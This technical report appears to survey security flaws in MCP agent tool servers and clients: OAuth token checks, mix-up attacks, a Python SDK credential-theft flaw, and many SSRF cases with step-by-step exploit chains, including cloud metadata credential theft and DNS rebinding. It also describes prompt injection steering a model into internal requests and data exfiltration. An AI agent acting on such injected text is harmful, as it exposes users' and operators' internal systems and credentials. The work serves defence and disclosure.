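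Until then, the tool server must still verify that each token was meant for it. It can check that the token's audience includes it, or rely on other evidence, such as its authorization server issuing tokens for no other service. If it can do neither, it must refuse every token from that authorization server. No one could then sign in, which gives the developer an obvious reason to remove the check.

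### What the server can use downstream

A tool server that may not forward the client's token still needs a credential for the service behind it. The most direct solution is a separate token for each user. The tool server sends the user through a second sign-in at the accounting service, which issues the tool server a token for that user. The accounting service can then apply the user's permissions, and its log can show both the user and the tool server. But the operator has to store a token for every user and make sure each call uses the right one. The second sign-in also makes the tool server a proxy, so it needs the user's consent for each client.

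Token exchange, defined in RFC 8693, avoids the second consent screen. The tool server sends the token it received to the authorization server and requests a new one for the accounting service. The authorization server checks that the old token is valid and that the tool server may act for this user at the accounting service, then issues a token with that service as its audience. The new token can name the user as the subject and the tool server as the party acting for the user. The standard also lets the authorization server omit the acting party, in which case the token may identify only the user to the accounting service. Token exchange works most easily inside one organisation, where both services trust the same authorization server.

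Companies often buy services from vendors that run their own authorization servers. A draft standard defines the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG) for this case, in which employees already sign in to outside services through the company's identity provider. A tool server that holds proof of an employee's sign-in sends it to that provider to request access to the accounting service. If company policy allows this, the provider returns a short-lived signed statement addressed to the accounting service's authorization server, which accepts it and issues an access token. An administrator's policy replaces a consent screen for each employee. The company can then grant and withdraw access in one place, but employees may not see which connections exist. An optional MCP extension uses the same method between the client and the tool server.

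The fourth option is a shared service account, a single login that the tool server uses for all its callers. It is the easiest to set up, since the operator only has to put a password or key in the server's configuration. It also satisfies the ban on passthrough, because the client's token never leaves the tool server.

But a service account recreates the confused deputy, because the accounting service receives the same permitted login on every request. If it received each user's own token, it would refuse a request for another company's books that the user has no right to access. The forty-company accounting server described earlier uses a service account, and an audience check would not protect it, because an employee who supplies another company's customer number has a genuine token meant for that server. Dissanayaka presents a fresh credential at every step as the direct defence against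 confused deputies, but this overstates the protection when the fresh credential is a service account.

The tool server must therefore check what each user may see, because the accounting service no longer can. Before forwarding any call, it has to take the user's identity from the verified token, look up which companies that user may see, and check the customer number against them. If the identity came from the call's arguments instead, the caller could change it along with the customer number. The MCP guide recommends the same precaution when a server gives the client an identifier for stored work, such as a shopping cart, to send back with later calls. The server should store the cart under both the identifier and the user ID from the token, so that another user who guesses the identifier can't retrieve the cart.

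The developer has to repeat these checks in every tool, and missing them in one tool exposes everything the service account can reach through that tool. If the service behind the server supports permissions for individual users, a separate token for each user is safer. A service account is reasonable when all callers have the same rights, as with a public data set, or when the service doesn't distinguish between users.

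### Akamai's review of back-end connections

Akamai, a network and security company, used an automated tool with AI support to review how about 300 official MCP servers communicate with the systems behind them. It presented the work at two conferences in 2026. MCP leaves developers to decide how a server stores its credentials and what privileges it has at the back end. The researchers were surprised to find no baseline of security across the servers. They describe flaws in three servers, all for databases.

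- The server for Apache Doris checked each user's token, assigned a clearance level and validated queries. It did not validate the database name, which it placed at the front of the SQL command, and its validator read only the first part of that command. An attacker with access to a connected client could therefore run commands of their own on the database. Apache released a patch in December 2025.
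- StarTree's server for Apache Pinot required no authentication over HTTP. Its only check on a query was that the text began with "SELECT", so anyone who could reach the server could read any table. The flaw received the maximum severity score, 10.0. StarTree added OAuth as an option in October 2025, which reduces the danger, but according to Akamai the faulty query check is still in the code.
- A component of Alibaba's RDS server let anyone who could connect search an index of database structures, which may include table names and other sensitive details. Alibaba decided not to fix this, and Akamai referred the case to the CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities.

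The Pinot case fits the confused-deputy pattern, although Akamai doesn't discuss confused deputies or service accounts. Someone with no database login sends a query, and the server runs it over its own connection. An audience check would have blocked that caller. It would not have helped with Doris, where the server did verify the caller's token, but the caller then changed the command through an unchecked field. The server has to verify who is calling and also limit what the call can do with the server's own login.

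Akamai calls the three cases representative of a broader problem but doesn't report how many of the 300 servers had missing authentication or excessive database rights. It recommends authenticating callers at the connection, validating every parameter on the server, and giving the server only the back-end privileges it needs.

### When the client sends a code to the wrong server

A client can make a similar mistake by sending a secret to the wrong party. An MCP client may connect to many tool servers, each of which names its own authorization server. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) points out that these authorization servers may belong to different organisations. A malicious one may be able to collect codes that an honest one issued, which OAuth specialists call a mix-up attack.

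Suppose a user's assistant can reach the company's accounting tool server, and the user then connects the assistant to a weather tool that an attacker runs.

1. The weather tool names the attacker's authorization server. The client notes that it is signing in there and opens the attacker's sign-in link in the browser.
2. The attacker's server redirects the browser to the company's authorization server. It copies the client's PKCE challenge into the new link and asks for access to the accounting tool server.
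3. The user sees the company's real sign-in page with the assistant's real name on it, and approves. If the company's server remembers an earlier consent, the user may see no question at all.
4. The company's server sends the browser back to the assistant with an authorization code.
5. The client matches the code to the sign-in it began in step 1 and sends it to the attacker's server, together with the PKCE secret.
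6. The attacker redeems the code and the secret at the company's server and receives an access token.

PKCE fails because the client itself gives the secret away. The audience check fails too, since the token really is for the accounting tool server. Client metadata documents make step 2 easier, because a client that uses one has the same public ID at every authorization server.

Lauber (2026), in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*, weighs two OAuth defences for MCP. In the first, a client uses a different redirect address for each authorization server, so the address the browser returns to shows which server sent it there. However, a client metadata document is a fixed file and can't list an address for every authorization server the client might meet. Lauber therefore chose the second defence, in which the authorization server identifies itself in its response. Meyer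 zu Selhausen and Fett had already defined a parameter for this, called `iss` (short for issuer), in *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification*.

Under the 2026-07-28 revision, the client must record the expected issuer before it opens the browser. When the browser returns, the client must apply the following rules before it sends the code anywhere.

| Does the expected server's metadata promise `iss`? | Does the response contain `iss`? | What the client must do |
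|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer, and stop if they differ |
| Yes | No | Reject the response |
| No | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer, and stop if they differ |
| No | No | Proceed |

The comparison is exact, so even an extra slash at the end of the address counts as a difference. In the weather example, the client has recorded the attacker's server but the response contains the company's identifier, so the client stops after step 4 and the attacker gets nothing.

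An attacker can exploit the last row, which lets the client proceed when the server's metadata doesn't promise `iss` and the response doesn't include it. In a mix-up, the client checks the metadata of the attacker's server, because that is the server it expects a response from, and the attacker will leave out the promise. If the company's server also omits `iss` from its response, the client follows the rules and sends the code to the attacker. A client can't close this gap alone without rejecting honest authorization servers that don't send the parameter.

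The current revision only recommends that authorization servers include `iss`. Lauber says this is because not all of them do so yet. According to Model Context Protocol, a future revision is expected to require it.

### The flaw in the Python library

The issuer check also fails if the client records a false issuer at the start. An attacker's metadata could name the company's authorization server as the issuer but give the attacker's address for redeeming codes. The company's server would return its genuine identifier, and the client would find a match and send the code to the attacker. The client must therefore also confirm that the issuer named in the metadata matches the issuer whose metadata it requested.

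The official Python library for building MCP clients and servers did not always do this. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports, from the maintainers' advisory and the security firm Cycode, that a malicious tool server could misdirect a client built on the library, either by naming the attacker's own authorization server or by supplying metadata that named the real one but sent the credentials elsewhere. The client then gave the attacker its authorization code, PKCE secret and client secret (a long-lived password that identifies the program to the authorization server). Cycode completed the whole exchange in a test and obtained a valid access token with all the application's permissions.

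*mcp oauth metadata credential theft* describes a similar attack that requires a victim to connect to the attacker's server but doesn't require the attacker to have a special position on the network. MCP users routinely make such connections when they try third-party tools.

The flaw affected versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1 of the library. Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 1.29.0*, a compatibility page checked on 31 July 2026, had already recorded that the older line did no issuer validation and that the 2.x line had added some. The 2.x versions were still vulnerable, so a library's issuer handling is weak evidence that its clients are safe.

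The flaw scores 6.5 out of 10 for a client that signs in a person, because someone has to start the sign-in and approve it, though on a genuine login page. It scores 7.5 for programs that sign in by themselves with a stored credential. Such a program opens no browser and receives no authorization response, so it has no `iss` value to compare. Its credential must be tied in advance to the authorization server it belongs to. According to Tabata, the 2026-07-28 revision reinforces this rule by keeping a client's credentials bound to the authorization server that issued them.

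The maintainers fixed the flaw in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, where the client determines which authorization server to expect before it fetches any metadata. The Hacker News advises operators to clear stored client registrations once after upgrading, since older ones are not tied to an authorization server. If a client may have connected to an untrusted tool server, its operator should also replace the client secret and revoke its tokens.

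The upgrade alone changes nothing for programs that sign in by themselves. Their developers must also name the correct authorization server in the `issuer` setting. Otherwise, the program still uses whichever authorization server the tool server specifies. Version 1.30.0 issues a deprecation warning if the setting is missing, but Python hides such warnings by default.

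## How does an agent system come to send requests into a private network?

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) requires no stolen token, because the internal services it reaches trust any connection from inside their network. The attacker only has to supply an address that a program inside that network will fetch. In an agent system, that program may be a tool server, a client or an authorization server.

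### A tool that fetches an address

Suppose a company runs a tool server on a rented cloud machine. One of its tools fetches a web page and returns the text so an assistant can summarise it. An attack on this tool takes five steps.

1. The tool server receives a call whose argument is an address. The attacker has chosen the address, either by sending the call or by planting text that led the model to produce it.
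2. The server looks up the machine that the address names. Here it is an internal administration page.
3. The server connects to that machine. The company's firewall blocks connections from the internet, but this one starts inside the network.
4. The administration page accepts the connection because of where it came from, and returns its contents.
5. The tool server returns those contents as the tool result, exactly as it would return a news article. If a model made the call, the client passes the result to the model, which reads it as more text.

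The attacker could not have made the connection in step 3. Internet routers do not carry traffic to private addresses, such as those that begin with 10 or 192.168. A service on a loopback address, like `localhost`, accepts connections only from its own machine, and many databases have no other protection. The tool server can reach both kinds of address.

### Calling the server or steering the model

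An attacker who can connect to the tool server can call its tools directly, without a model, and receive the results. The security company Tenable showed this with the Microsoft Learn MCP Server, which gives agents access to Microsoft's documentation. The server fetched a Google page and returned its text, and any remote caller could have made the same request without logging in. Open servers are fairly easy to find. GuidePoint Security probed nearly 62,000 endpoints and found 2,305 open MCP servers at 2,042 IP addresses, although scanning artefacts inflated some of the results.

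An attacker who can't connect may still produce the same call through injected text. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-5276* describes such a flaw in every version of mcp-markdownify-server, which converts web pages and other material to Markdown. If the user's AI application reads a crafted prompt, it can trigger any of three tools that fetch addresses without restriction.

When an attacker triggers a request through injected text, the result arrives in the victim's conversation, where the attacker can't see it. The attacker must also get the model to send the result out, for example by fetching an attacker-owned address that contains the stolen data. The model may not comply, and the user may notice. Pluto Security's *MCPwnfluence* calls prompt injection noisy and indirect for this reason. But prompt injection can reach servers that no outsider can connect to, including local ones on stdio. Authentication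 does not stop it, because the call comes from the user's real client with a valid token.

An SSRF attack is "blind" when the attacker can't see the response. Even then, the request may change something in an internal service, and the time the server takes to report an error can reveal whether a machine exists at an address.

### From one request to cloud credentials

The most valuable target on a rented cloud machine is usually the metadata service. The cloud provider runs it so that programs on the machine can look up the machine's settings and get temporary credentials for the cloud account, so developers don't have to store a permanent key on the machine. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Microsoft all offer it at 169.254.169.254, an address that works only from the machine itself.

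IMDSv1, the older version of AWS's instance metadata service, requires no password because only the machine's own programs should be able to reach it. A tool that fetches any address lets an attacker reach it too. An attacker who knows the name of the role that the operator assigned to the machine can get temporary credentials for that role with one request. Otherwise, a first request returns the name and a second returns the credentials. GitLab's *GHSA-hv85-774v-26fg* (2026) describes this attack on a server called auth-fetch-mcp, which returned the credentials in its tool response. A second tool on the same server could write them to disk.

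Once attackers have the credentials, they no longer need the tool server. The credentials work from any computer until they expire. Depending on the role's permissions, the damage may be limited to one storage folder or extend to the whole account.

The newer version, IMDSv2, requires a program to get a session token with a different type of HTTP request and include that token in every later request. A tool that only reads pages cannot do either. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways for Cloud* reports that most AWS instances still rely on IMDSv1.

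### Google's MCP Toolbox

A caller can cause a request to an internal address while controlling only part of the original URL. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases includes a general tool for calling web services, in which the developer fixes the service's address and the caller supplies part of the path. The Toolbox cleaned up that input, but its HTTP client followed every redirect and didn't check which machine it was about to contact. If a crafted path made the service reply with a redirect to an internal address, the client sent a request there.

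Google wrote the public record of this flaw, *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (MITRE, 2026), and credits the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin with finding it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists no known exploitation in its assessment. According to the security company IONIX, Google released the fix on 18 June 2026, six weeks before the record appeared.

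Google scored the flaw 8.0 out of 10, while exploitDog's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) gives a score of 6.1 from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The scores are not directly comparable because they use different versions of the scoring system, but they also rest on different assumptions. Google assumed that the attacker can do serious harm without any help from a user. NVD assumed that a user must take part and that the harm is low, as AKAOMA's *CVE-2026-14540 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026) shows. Google's description of the flaw covers both an attacker who calls the server directly, which fits Google's assumptions, and one who has to wait for a user's agent to read planted text, which fits NVD's.

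### mcp-atlassian

The open-source server mcp-atlassian, which has more than four million downloads, connects assistants to Jira and Confluence, Atlassian's products for tracking work and sharing documents. Pluto Security found that the server would connect to whatever address a caller put in the request header that names the Atlassian site. When the server ran over HTTP, it also accepted connections from the whole local network by default and required no authentication.

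This request forgery flaw, CVE-2026-27826, lets an attacker probe the network from the server. It does not expose the user's Atlassian password, because the attacker must supply a token with the address, and any made-up token will do. The flaw is more dangerous when combined with CVE-2026-27825, which let the server's download tool write a file anywhere on the machine.

1. The attacker finds the server on a shared network, such as a café's Wi-Fi, and starts a session.
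2. The attacker names their own machine as the Atlassian site.
3. The attacker calls the upload tool with the location of a private key or a password file. The server reads the file and sends it to the attacker.
4. The attacker calls the download tool. The attacker's machine supplies a malicious file, and the server saves it where the computer will later run it.

Here the server sends the forged request to the attacker's machine, which anyone could contact. The attacker exploits the server's authority over the victim's files, using the false address to receive those files and supply new ones. In its summary, Pluto Security says the attacker can execute code as root, the most powerful account on a machine. That depends on the server itself running as root, which is common in containers but less so on a laptop.

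Pluto Security alerted the maintainer on 10 February 2026, and the fixed version came out two weeks later. The copy on Docker Hub, where many people get such programs, remained vulnerable until 3 March.

### Microsoft's MarkItDown server

MarkItDown converts documents to Markdown, and its MCP server lets an agent request a conversion by giving the document's address. BlueRock, a security company, found that the server would open any web address or local file. Petri reports that an attacker could use this to extract cloud credentials from an AWS machine that still used IMDSv1.

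Microsoft disputes that this is a serious flaw. A spokesperson told the news site Dark Reading that the scenario does not create significant risk for customers, because a user would have to deliberately use the feature in a way Microsoft had not intended. OX Security reported a different problem, that any malicious program on the same computer could use the running server to read files outside the intended folder. Its *New MCP Security Flaws* reports that Microsoft rejected this finding as working as intended.

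Microsoft's position is reasonable when one person runs the converter and chooses the documents it converts. Opening the address is then the tool's purpose, and the user gains no access they lacked. The position is much weaker when several people share the server or the agent reads documents from strangers, because someone other than the user may then choose the address.

| Flaw | Affected versions | Severity | Fix |
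|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Toolbox, CVE-2026-14540 | 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 | 8.0 (Google), 6.1 (NVD) | 1.5.0 |
| mcp-atlassian, CVE-2026-27826 (request forgery) | Before 0.17.0 | 8.2 | 0.17.0 |
| mcp-atlassian, CVE-2026-27825 (file writing) | Before 0.17.0 | 9.1 | 0.17.0 |
| MarkItDown server | All, according to OX Security | High (OX Security, for file reading) | Microsoft rejected the report |

### Mohiuddin's five reports

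Mohiuddin reported the same type of flaw in Google's Toolbox and four other servers, which belong to JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate DINUM and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that all five owners have fixed it.

Google's record confirms the first case. For the other four, Stanciuc relies on Mohiuddin's account. According to Mohiuddin, JPMorgan's documentation-search server had two tools that fetched content. One accepted only approved domains, but the other fetched any address the caller supplied. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an AWS project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the adaptation introduced the flaw. Mohiuddin lists the finding as medium severity and writes that JPMorgan's security team confirmed it and deployed a fix.

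DINUM's server, which gives agents access to France's open-data platform, fetched addresses that data suppliers had provided. An attacker could put an address in the data, and such a server would fetch it when somebody's agent asked for it, so the attacker would not need to call the server or write a prompt. Mohiuddin also says that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, have unresolved findings.

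In May 2026, he argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams sharing no code or owner would all produce it. He sees the five fixes as confirmation.

They are good evidence against the explanation that everyone copied the same faulty library. Teams outside his five have made the same mistake. Barnes describes it in version 1.0.0 of the Laravel AI SDK, where a chat endpoint fetched files from addresses supplied by the caller (5.3, moderate). INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10662* (2026) records it in blender-mcp, which fetched ZIP files from any address (low). The most recent example, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026), dates from 2 December and scores 9.2. The flaw is in the mcp-fetch-server functions that should have validated the address, and version 1.2.0 fixes it.

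But SSRF has been a common mistake among web developers for many years, so the prediction would have come true even if MCP were not at fault. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* describes it as an old web vulnerability in new packaging, and Elusive Thoughts (2026), a security blog, notes that the advice against it is not new. Five flawed servers prove little unless we know how many sound ones Mohiuddin examined. To show that MCP is at fault, he would have to compare MCP servers that fetch addresses with ordinary web services that do the same. One of the two tools in JPMorgan's server had the check, which also suggests an oversight more than a structural cause.

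A weaker version of his argument is easier to defend. An ordinary web service receives an address from a person or another program, but a tool server may receive one from a model that has just read a stranger's text, so even a server with only trusted users is exposed. The SSRF section of the official Model Context Protocol security guide covers clients and authorization servers but gives no advice for tool servers that fetch an address from a call's arguments.

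Mohiuddin goes further in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), an Internet-Draft written under his other surname. It claims that the MCP specification contains no binding security requirements. That is wrong, because the specification requires servers to reject tokens issued for other services. An Internet-Draft is a proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards. This one is an individual submission that the IETF has not endorsed, and it is due to expire on 3 December 2026.

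The draft describes Mohiuddin's scanner, mcp-safeguard, which sends a server requests to fetch a harmless page, a page that redirects to a forbidden address, and a metadata endpoint. The scanner reports a flaw if the server reaches a forbidden destination. Mohiuddin tested it only on servers built for the purpose, so the draft has no figures for real ones. The draft also describes a danger in servers that control a web browser. If the browser holds the user's logins, a forged request can reach the user's accounts as well as internal machines.

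Mohiuddin also considers what an attacker can do after the first request. He describes a pattern he calls "protocol pivoting", in which injected text makes an agent call an internal service through MCP. That agent then delegates a task to a second agent through another protocol, and the second agent inherits the first one's trust. The draft presents this as a pattern for further study and does not demonstrate it.

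### When connecting to a server is enough

A client can also send forged requests, before the user has called a single tool. When a tool server refuses a request for lack of a token, it tells the client where to find its sign-in details. The client fetches that address, and what it finds there leads it to others. A malicious tool server can therefore supply addresses at three points:

- **The refusal** gives the address of a metadata document. The client requests exactly that address, so the attacker controls all of it.
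- **The metadata document** names an authorization server. The client must try two or three standard locations on that server, according to Model Context Protocol, so the attacker chooses the machine but not the full path.
- **The authorization server's metadata** lists addresses for signing in and exchanging codes. The client sends data to some of them, which could change something in an internal service.

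In *MCP SSRF via OAuth PRM Discovery*, Belt tested the refusal with three programs on one computer: a malicious tool server on one port, a program that recorded every request on another, and an ordinary client built on the official Python library. Belt configured the client with only the tool server's address. When the client tried to connect, the tool server's refusal named the second port, and the client immediately sent a request there.

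The library compared the metadata document with the tool server's address only after fetching the document. Belt found the same order in the official TypeScript library's code and concludes that every client built on either library is vulnerable, including Claude Desktop and Claude Code. The demonstration, however, used a plain library client. Anthropic closed Belt's report as a duplicate of one it was already tracking.

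Belt proposes that the client should check, before fetching anything, that the metadata document is on the same server as the tools. This would stop the attack in the test but not every variant, contrary to Belt's claim, because an attacker can host a proper metadata document that names an internal machine as the authorization server. Authorization servers often run on a different machine from the tool server, so the client cannot simply require both to be on the same one.

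These attacks are normally blind, because the internal service replies to the client and the malicious server receives none of the response unless the client reveals part of it in an error message or a later request. Belt notes that credentials could also end up in the client's logs if a developer has turned on detailed logging.

The danger depends heavily on where the client runs. If it runs on a laptop, a forged request can reach programs on that laptop and machines on the office network. If a company hosts it in the cloud, the request may also reach a metadata service. The MCP guide requires developers of server-side clients to consider SSRF and take appropriate measures. It recommends, but does not require, specific measures such as blocking private addresses.

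Several hosted clients and related tools had no such protection during sign-in:

- **ToolHive** runs each MCP server in an isolated container, because it treats all of them as untrusted. The sign-in code ran outside the container, on the host machine, where a malicious remote server could direct it to internal addresses. ToolHive already had a function that rejected private addresses, but this code never called it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-58196* (2026) rates the flaw 4.7 and lists all versions before 0.31.0 as affected. An earlier ToolHive fix had closed a gap in the function itself, which made no difference here, as Miggo's *Security Advisory* explains.
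- **Gram**, a hosted service, would fetch internal addresses that an outside MCP server supplied. A developer proposed a check in March 2026, according to the code change published by Gram (2026).
- **Spring AI MCP Security**, a framework for Java developers, processed sign-in addresses without checking whether they led to internal machines. CraftedSignal reports that the flaw, CVE-2026-45609, affects installations that allow dynamic client registration.

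ToolHive's score is moderate because a user must first add the malicious server and the attacker may learn little. But adding a server is ordinary, and the user never sees or approves the internal address.

### When an authorization server fetches a client's description

An authorization server that accepts client metadata documents has a similar weakness, because an attacker can start a sign-in and give an internal address as the client's ID. The server must fetch these documents for clients it has never seen before, so the attacker doesn't need an existing relationship with it.

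The attacker will usually learn little from the reply. The authorization server rejects an internal administration page as an invalid client description, and the sign-in fails, but only after the server has sent the request. Client IDs of this kind must also begin with `https`, which rules out many internal services, including the AWS metadata service, unless the server follows a redirect to an unencrypted address.

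Few of the authorization servers that Obsidian Security tested accepted these documents, so this route is still limited. But such a flaw is unusually serious in an authorization server, because other services rely on the tokens it issues.

The official MCP Registry, a public directory of servers, had a similar problem. The Registry fetches a file from a publisher's domain to verify that the publisher controls it. It blocked private addresses, but versions before 1.7.7 missed some written in special IPv6 forms, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-44430* (2026). Anyone could trigger the request without logging in. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 6.3.

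### How common the flaw is

The most widely repeated figure comes from BlueRock's scan of more than 7,000 MCP servers. OpenClawAI reports that 36.7% were "potentially vulnerable" to SSRF, while CloudSEK calls the same 36.7% "vulnerable". The difference matters because a scan can flag a tool that fetches an address without establishing that an attacker could choose the address or reach anything valuable through it. BlueRock demonstrated the attack on MarkItDown, but this does not show that the other servers it flagged can be exploited.

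Smaller studies show how misleading such flags can be. For *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, Cankurt ran three scanners on 33 local servers. Pattern matching flagged 27 items, but review confirmed only 6 as genuine concerns. Nine of the flags came from one browser server that was working as intended. *Rethinking MCP Security*, a Fudan University study, calls the reliability of scanner-based assessments unclear.

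Other surveys count SSRF together with other types of flaws. The scanner maker Munio classified 243 servers, 31% of its sample, as having command injection, path traversal, SSRF or prompt injection. TrendAI counted 4,982 security issues of several types, including SSRF, in 2,259 servers.

The most careful check is in Oliveira and Fiser's *Hunt Them All*. They used an AI agent to search more than 19,000 open-source MCP repositories for flaws of all kinds, and it reported 17,558. A second pass reduced these to just over 15,000. They drew a random sample of 2,287, and another AI agent judged 438 to be real. They examined those 438 by hand and confirmed 93, or about 4% of the sample.

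SQL injection, remote code execution, path traversal and authentication bypass account for 75% of the 93 confirmed flaws, so at most 23 can be SSRF, or about 1% of the sampled reports. The true number could be higher, because nobody checked the 1,849 reports that the last agent rejected. The reviewers also set aside some flaws in stdio servers because they reasoned that an attacker able to contact such a server directly would already have more serious access. They did not account for an attacker who reaches the server through injected text.

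Oliveira and Fiser apply the 4% rate to all 19,000 repositories and estimate that about 770 contain exploitable flaws. But the rate is the share of reported flaws that are real, not a share of repositories, so it also can't be compared directly with BlueRock's 36.7%, which is a share of servers. Applying the rate to the 15,000 reports they sampled from gives roughly 610 real flaws, some of which may be in the same repository.

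## Which checks stop forged requests, and how do they fail?

A program that fetches an address can refuse the request when it reads the address, when it looks up the machine's IP address, when it connects, and each time a reply redirects it. If the program lets the request through, the network or the target machine may still block it. Many of the servers described above had no such checks, but others had several and still let attackers through.

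### A list of allowed destinations

The first check compares the host named in the address with a list of approved hosts and refuses all others. It suits a server that works with a few known services. According to Mohiuddin's account in Stanciuc, Weaviate fixed its server this way by limiting the endpoint settings of its Google module to Google's API hosts.

With an exact list of allowed addresses, the developer doesn't have to know which addresses are dangerous, and an attacker gains nothing by writing an internal address in an unusual form. A looser list, such as one that accepts every subdomain of a hosting service, is weaker because an attacker can rent a subdomain. The check also fails if the program applies it only to the first request and not to redirects. Developers using Google's Toolbox fixed the service's address in advance, which amounts to a list of one, but a redirect could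 still take the client somewhere else.

Someone has to maintain the list, and a tool for reading any page on the web can't have one.

### HTTPS only

A program that insists on HTTPS can't get anything from the many internal services that accept only unencrypted HTTP.

HTTPS also stops some forged requests, because the client checks that the other machine has a valid certificate for the name in the address before sending the request. If an attacker's domain resolves to an internal machine, that machine won't have a certificate for the domain, and the client will stop. The client has already opened a connection by then, so the attacker may still learn from the timing that the machine exists. The check doesn't help when the attacker gives the real name of an internal service that has a valid certificate.

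The Model Context Protocol guide *security best practices* allows unencrypted HTTP to loopback addresses during development because developers often test programs on their own machines without certificates. A client that keeps this exception in production leaves the services on its own machine exposed. An HTTPS rule also prevents a web-reading tool from reading older sites that never adopted encryption.

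### Private and reserved addresses

A program can instead block the addresses that no outsider should reach, such as private networks, its own machine, and the "link-local" range that contains the cloud metadata services. This works for tools that need the whole public web. But the program must recognise an internal address in every form an attacker might use, including decimal, octal or hexadecimal notation, or inside an IPv6 address. The check and the HTTP client are often separate code, so the check may allow an address that the client reads as internal.

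The developer of mcp-fetch-server has had to repair this check twice. In early versions, the function meant to recognise private addresses received the whole URL instead of just the hostname, so the check didn't block them. Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-fetch-server package* (2025) advised users to upgrade to version 1.1.0. That was also the first version with a second flaw, CVE-2026-141591, which let attackers bypass the check and which OffSeq recorded almost a year later. Its severity score of 9.2 assumes that an attacker needs no login and can read internal data but not change it. OffSeq found no sign of exploitation, and notes that only one organisation has scored the flaw.

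An attacker could bypass the guard in another project, mcp-fetch, with an internal IPv6 address, which a URL encloses in square brackets. Glama's *RELEASE NOTES v1.5.1* (2025) lists blocked address ranges, a check on the results of name lookups, and validation of up to three redirects. But the guard left the brackets on, so it didn't recognise the text as an IP address and skipped the tests for private ones, according to VulnCheck's *mcp-fetch through 1.6.3 Server-Side Request Forgery via Unstripped IPv6 Literal Brackets*. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Open-Websearch package* (2026) describes the same mistake in a web-search server, which then returned the internal page to the caller.

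Two further cases also involve IPv6:

- In auth-fetch-mcp, the URL parser rewrote an IPv4 address inside an IPv6 one in hexadecimal. The check looked only for the usual form with dots, as INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49857* (2026) explains.
- The open-source agent OpenClaw failed to block four special-purpose IPv6 ranges, according to GCVE (2026).

The MCP guide advises developers not to write this check themselves, because attackers know the address notations that home-made versions miss. A maintained library can convert the address to a number and test it against the forbidden ranges, however the address is written.

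Blocking private addresses also blocks legitimate work, since a tool server for a company's own database usually has to connect to one. Developers therefore add a setting that allows these connections. In yawlabs' *fetch-mcp*, according to its description, users permit private machines with a setting on the individual request. If the model fills in that setting, text planted in a web page could lead it to turn the protection off. *Safe Fetch MCP Server* has a setting called `SAFE_FETCH_ALLOW_LOCAL` for trusted local development, and keeps the cloud metadata address blocked even when the setting is on. A setting controlled by the operator is safer because nobody can change it through a tool call.

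### Redirects

Web servers often redirect clients to another address, and most HTTP libraries follow the redirect automatically. A program that checks only the first address will then connect to one it hasn't checked.

Kimi Code, a coding agent from Moonshot AI, checked only the first address against a fixed list of forbidden hostnames and IP addresses, and didn't check again after a redirect. JFrog's *Kimi Code is vulnerable to a FetchURL SSRF Protection Bypass* (2026) explains that a public page could therefore redirect the agent to an internal machine. The check also didn't resolve hostnames, so an attacker could use a public hostname that resolved to an internal address. By default, the fetching tool ran without asking the user. JFrog rates the flaw 5.5, and versions 0.27.0 and later are not affected.

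A developer can turn off automatic redirects and have the program run every check on each new address before following it. Refusing all redirects would be simpler, but it would break shortened links and links to pages that have moved. The program should also stop sending the user's credentials when a redirect leads to a different site, as yawlabs says its server does. Otherwise, a permitted service could redirect the program to an attacker's public server, which no private-address check would block, and the attacker would receive the credentials.

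### DNS rebinding

Looking up a domain name's IP address before approving a request closes the second hole in Kimi Code, but an attacker can get around this check with DNS rebinding. A domain's owner controls which IP address the name leads to and how long other computers may cache it, so an attacker who owns the domain can change the address after the check and before the connection.

Suppose a tool server looks up the attacker's domain, checks the IP address it gets back, and then passes the domain name to its HTTP client. The timings are illustrative.

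| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | A tool call asks the server to fetch a page from the attacker's domain. |
| 1 ms | The server's check looks up the domain. |
| 30 ms | The attacker's DNS server returns a public address and marks the answer as valid for zero seconds. |
| 31 ms | The check approves the address and passes the domain name to the HTTP client. |
| 32 ms | The client looks up the name again, because the first answer has expired. |
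| 61 ms | The attacker's DNS server now returns the address of an internal machine. |
| 62 ms | The client connects to the internal machine. |

The check worked correctly at 31 milliseconds, but it approved a different machine from the one the client contacted. A faster check wouldn't help, because the attacker doesn't need precise timing. Their DNS server can give a different answer to the second query.

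The remedy, called pinning, is to look up the name once, check the address, and connect to that same address without a second lookup. If the lookup returns several addresses, the program must check them all, because an attacker could put a public address first and an internal one second. The program must also repeat the whole procedure after each redirect. According to their developers, yawlabs' server and *Safe Fetch MCP Server* both work this way, but such descriptions may not be reliable, since mcp-fetch's release notes also sounded thorough. Stanciuc reports that Google's fix for the Toolbox includes a guard against rebinding and lists of allowed and blocked IP ranges.

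Pinning barely slows requests but takes some care to program. The client must connect to the IP address while still checking the certificate against the hostname, so the developer can't just replace the hostname in the URL. Pinning is even harder when the tool opens pages in a real browser, because the browser does its own DNS lookups and a page can make it request images, scripts and other URLs that don't go through the tool server's check.

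### Tools that go around the check

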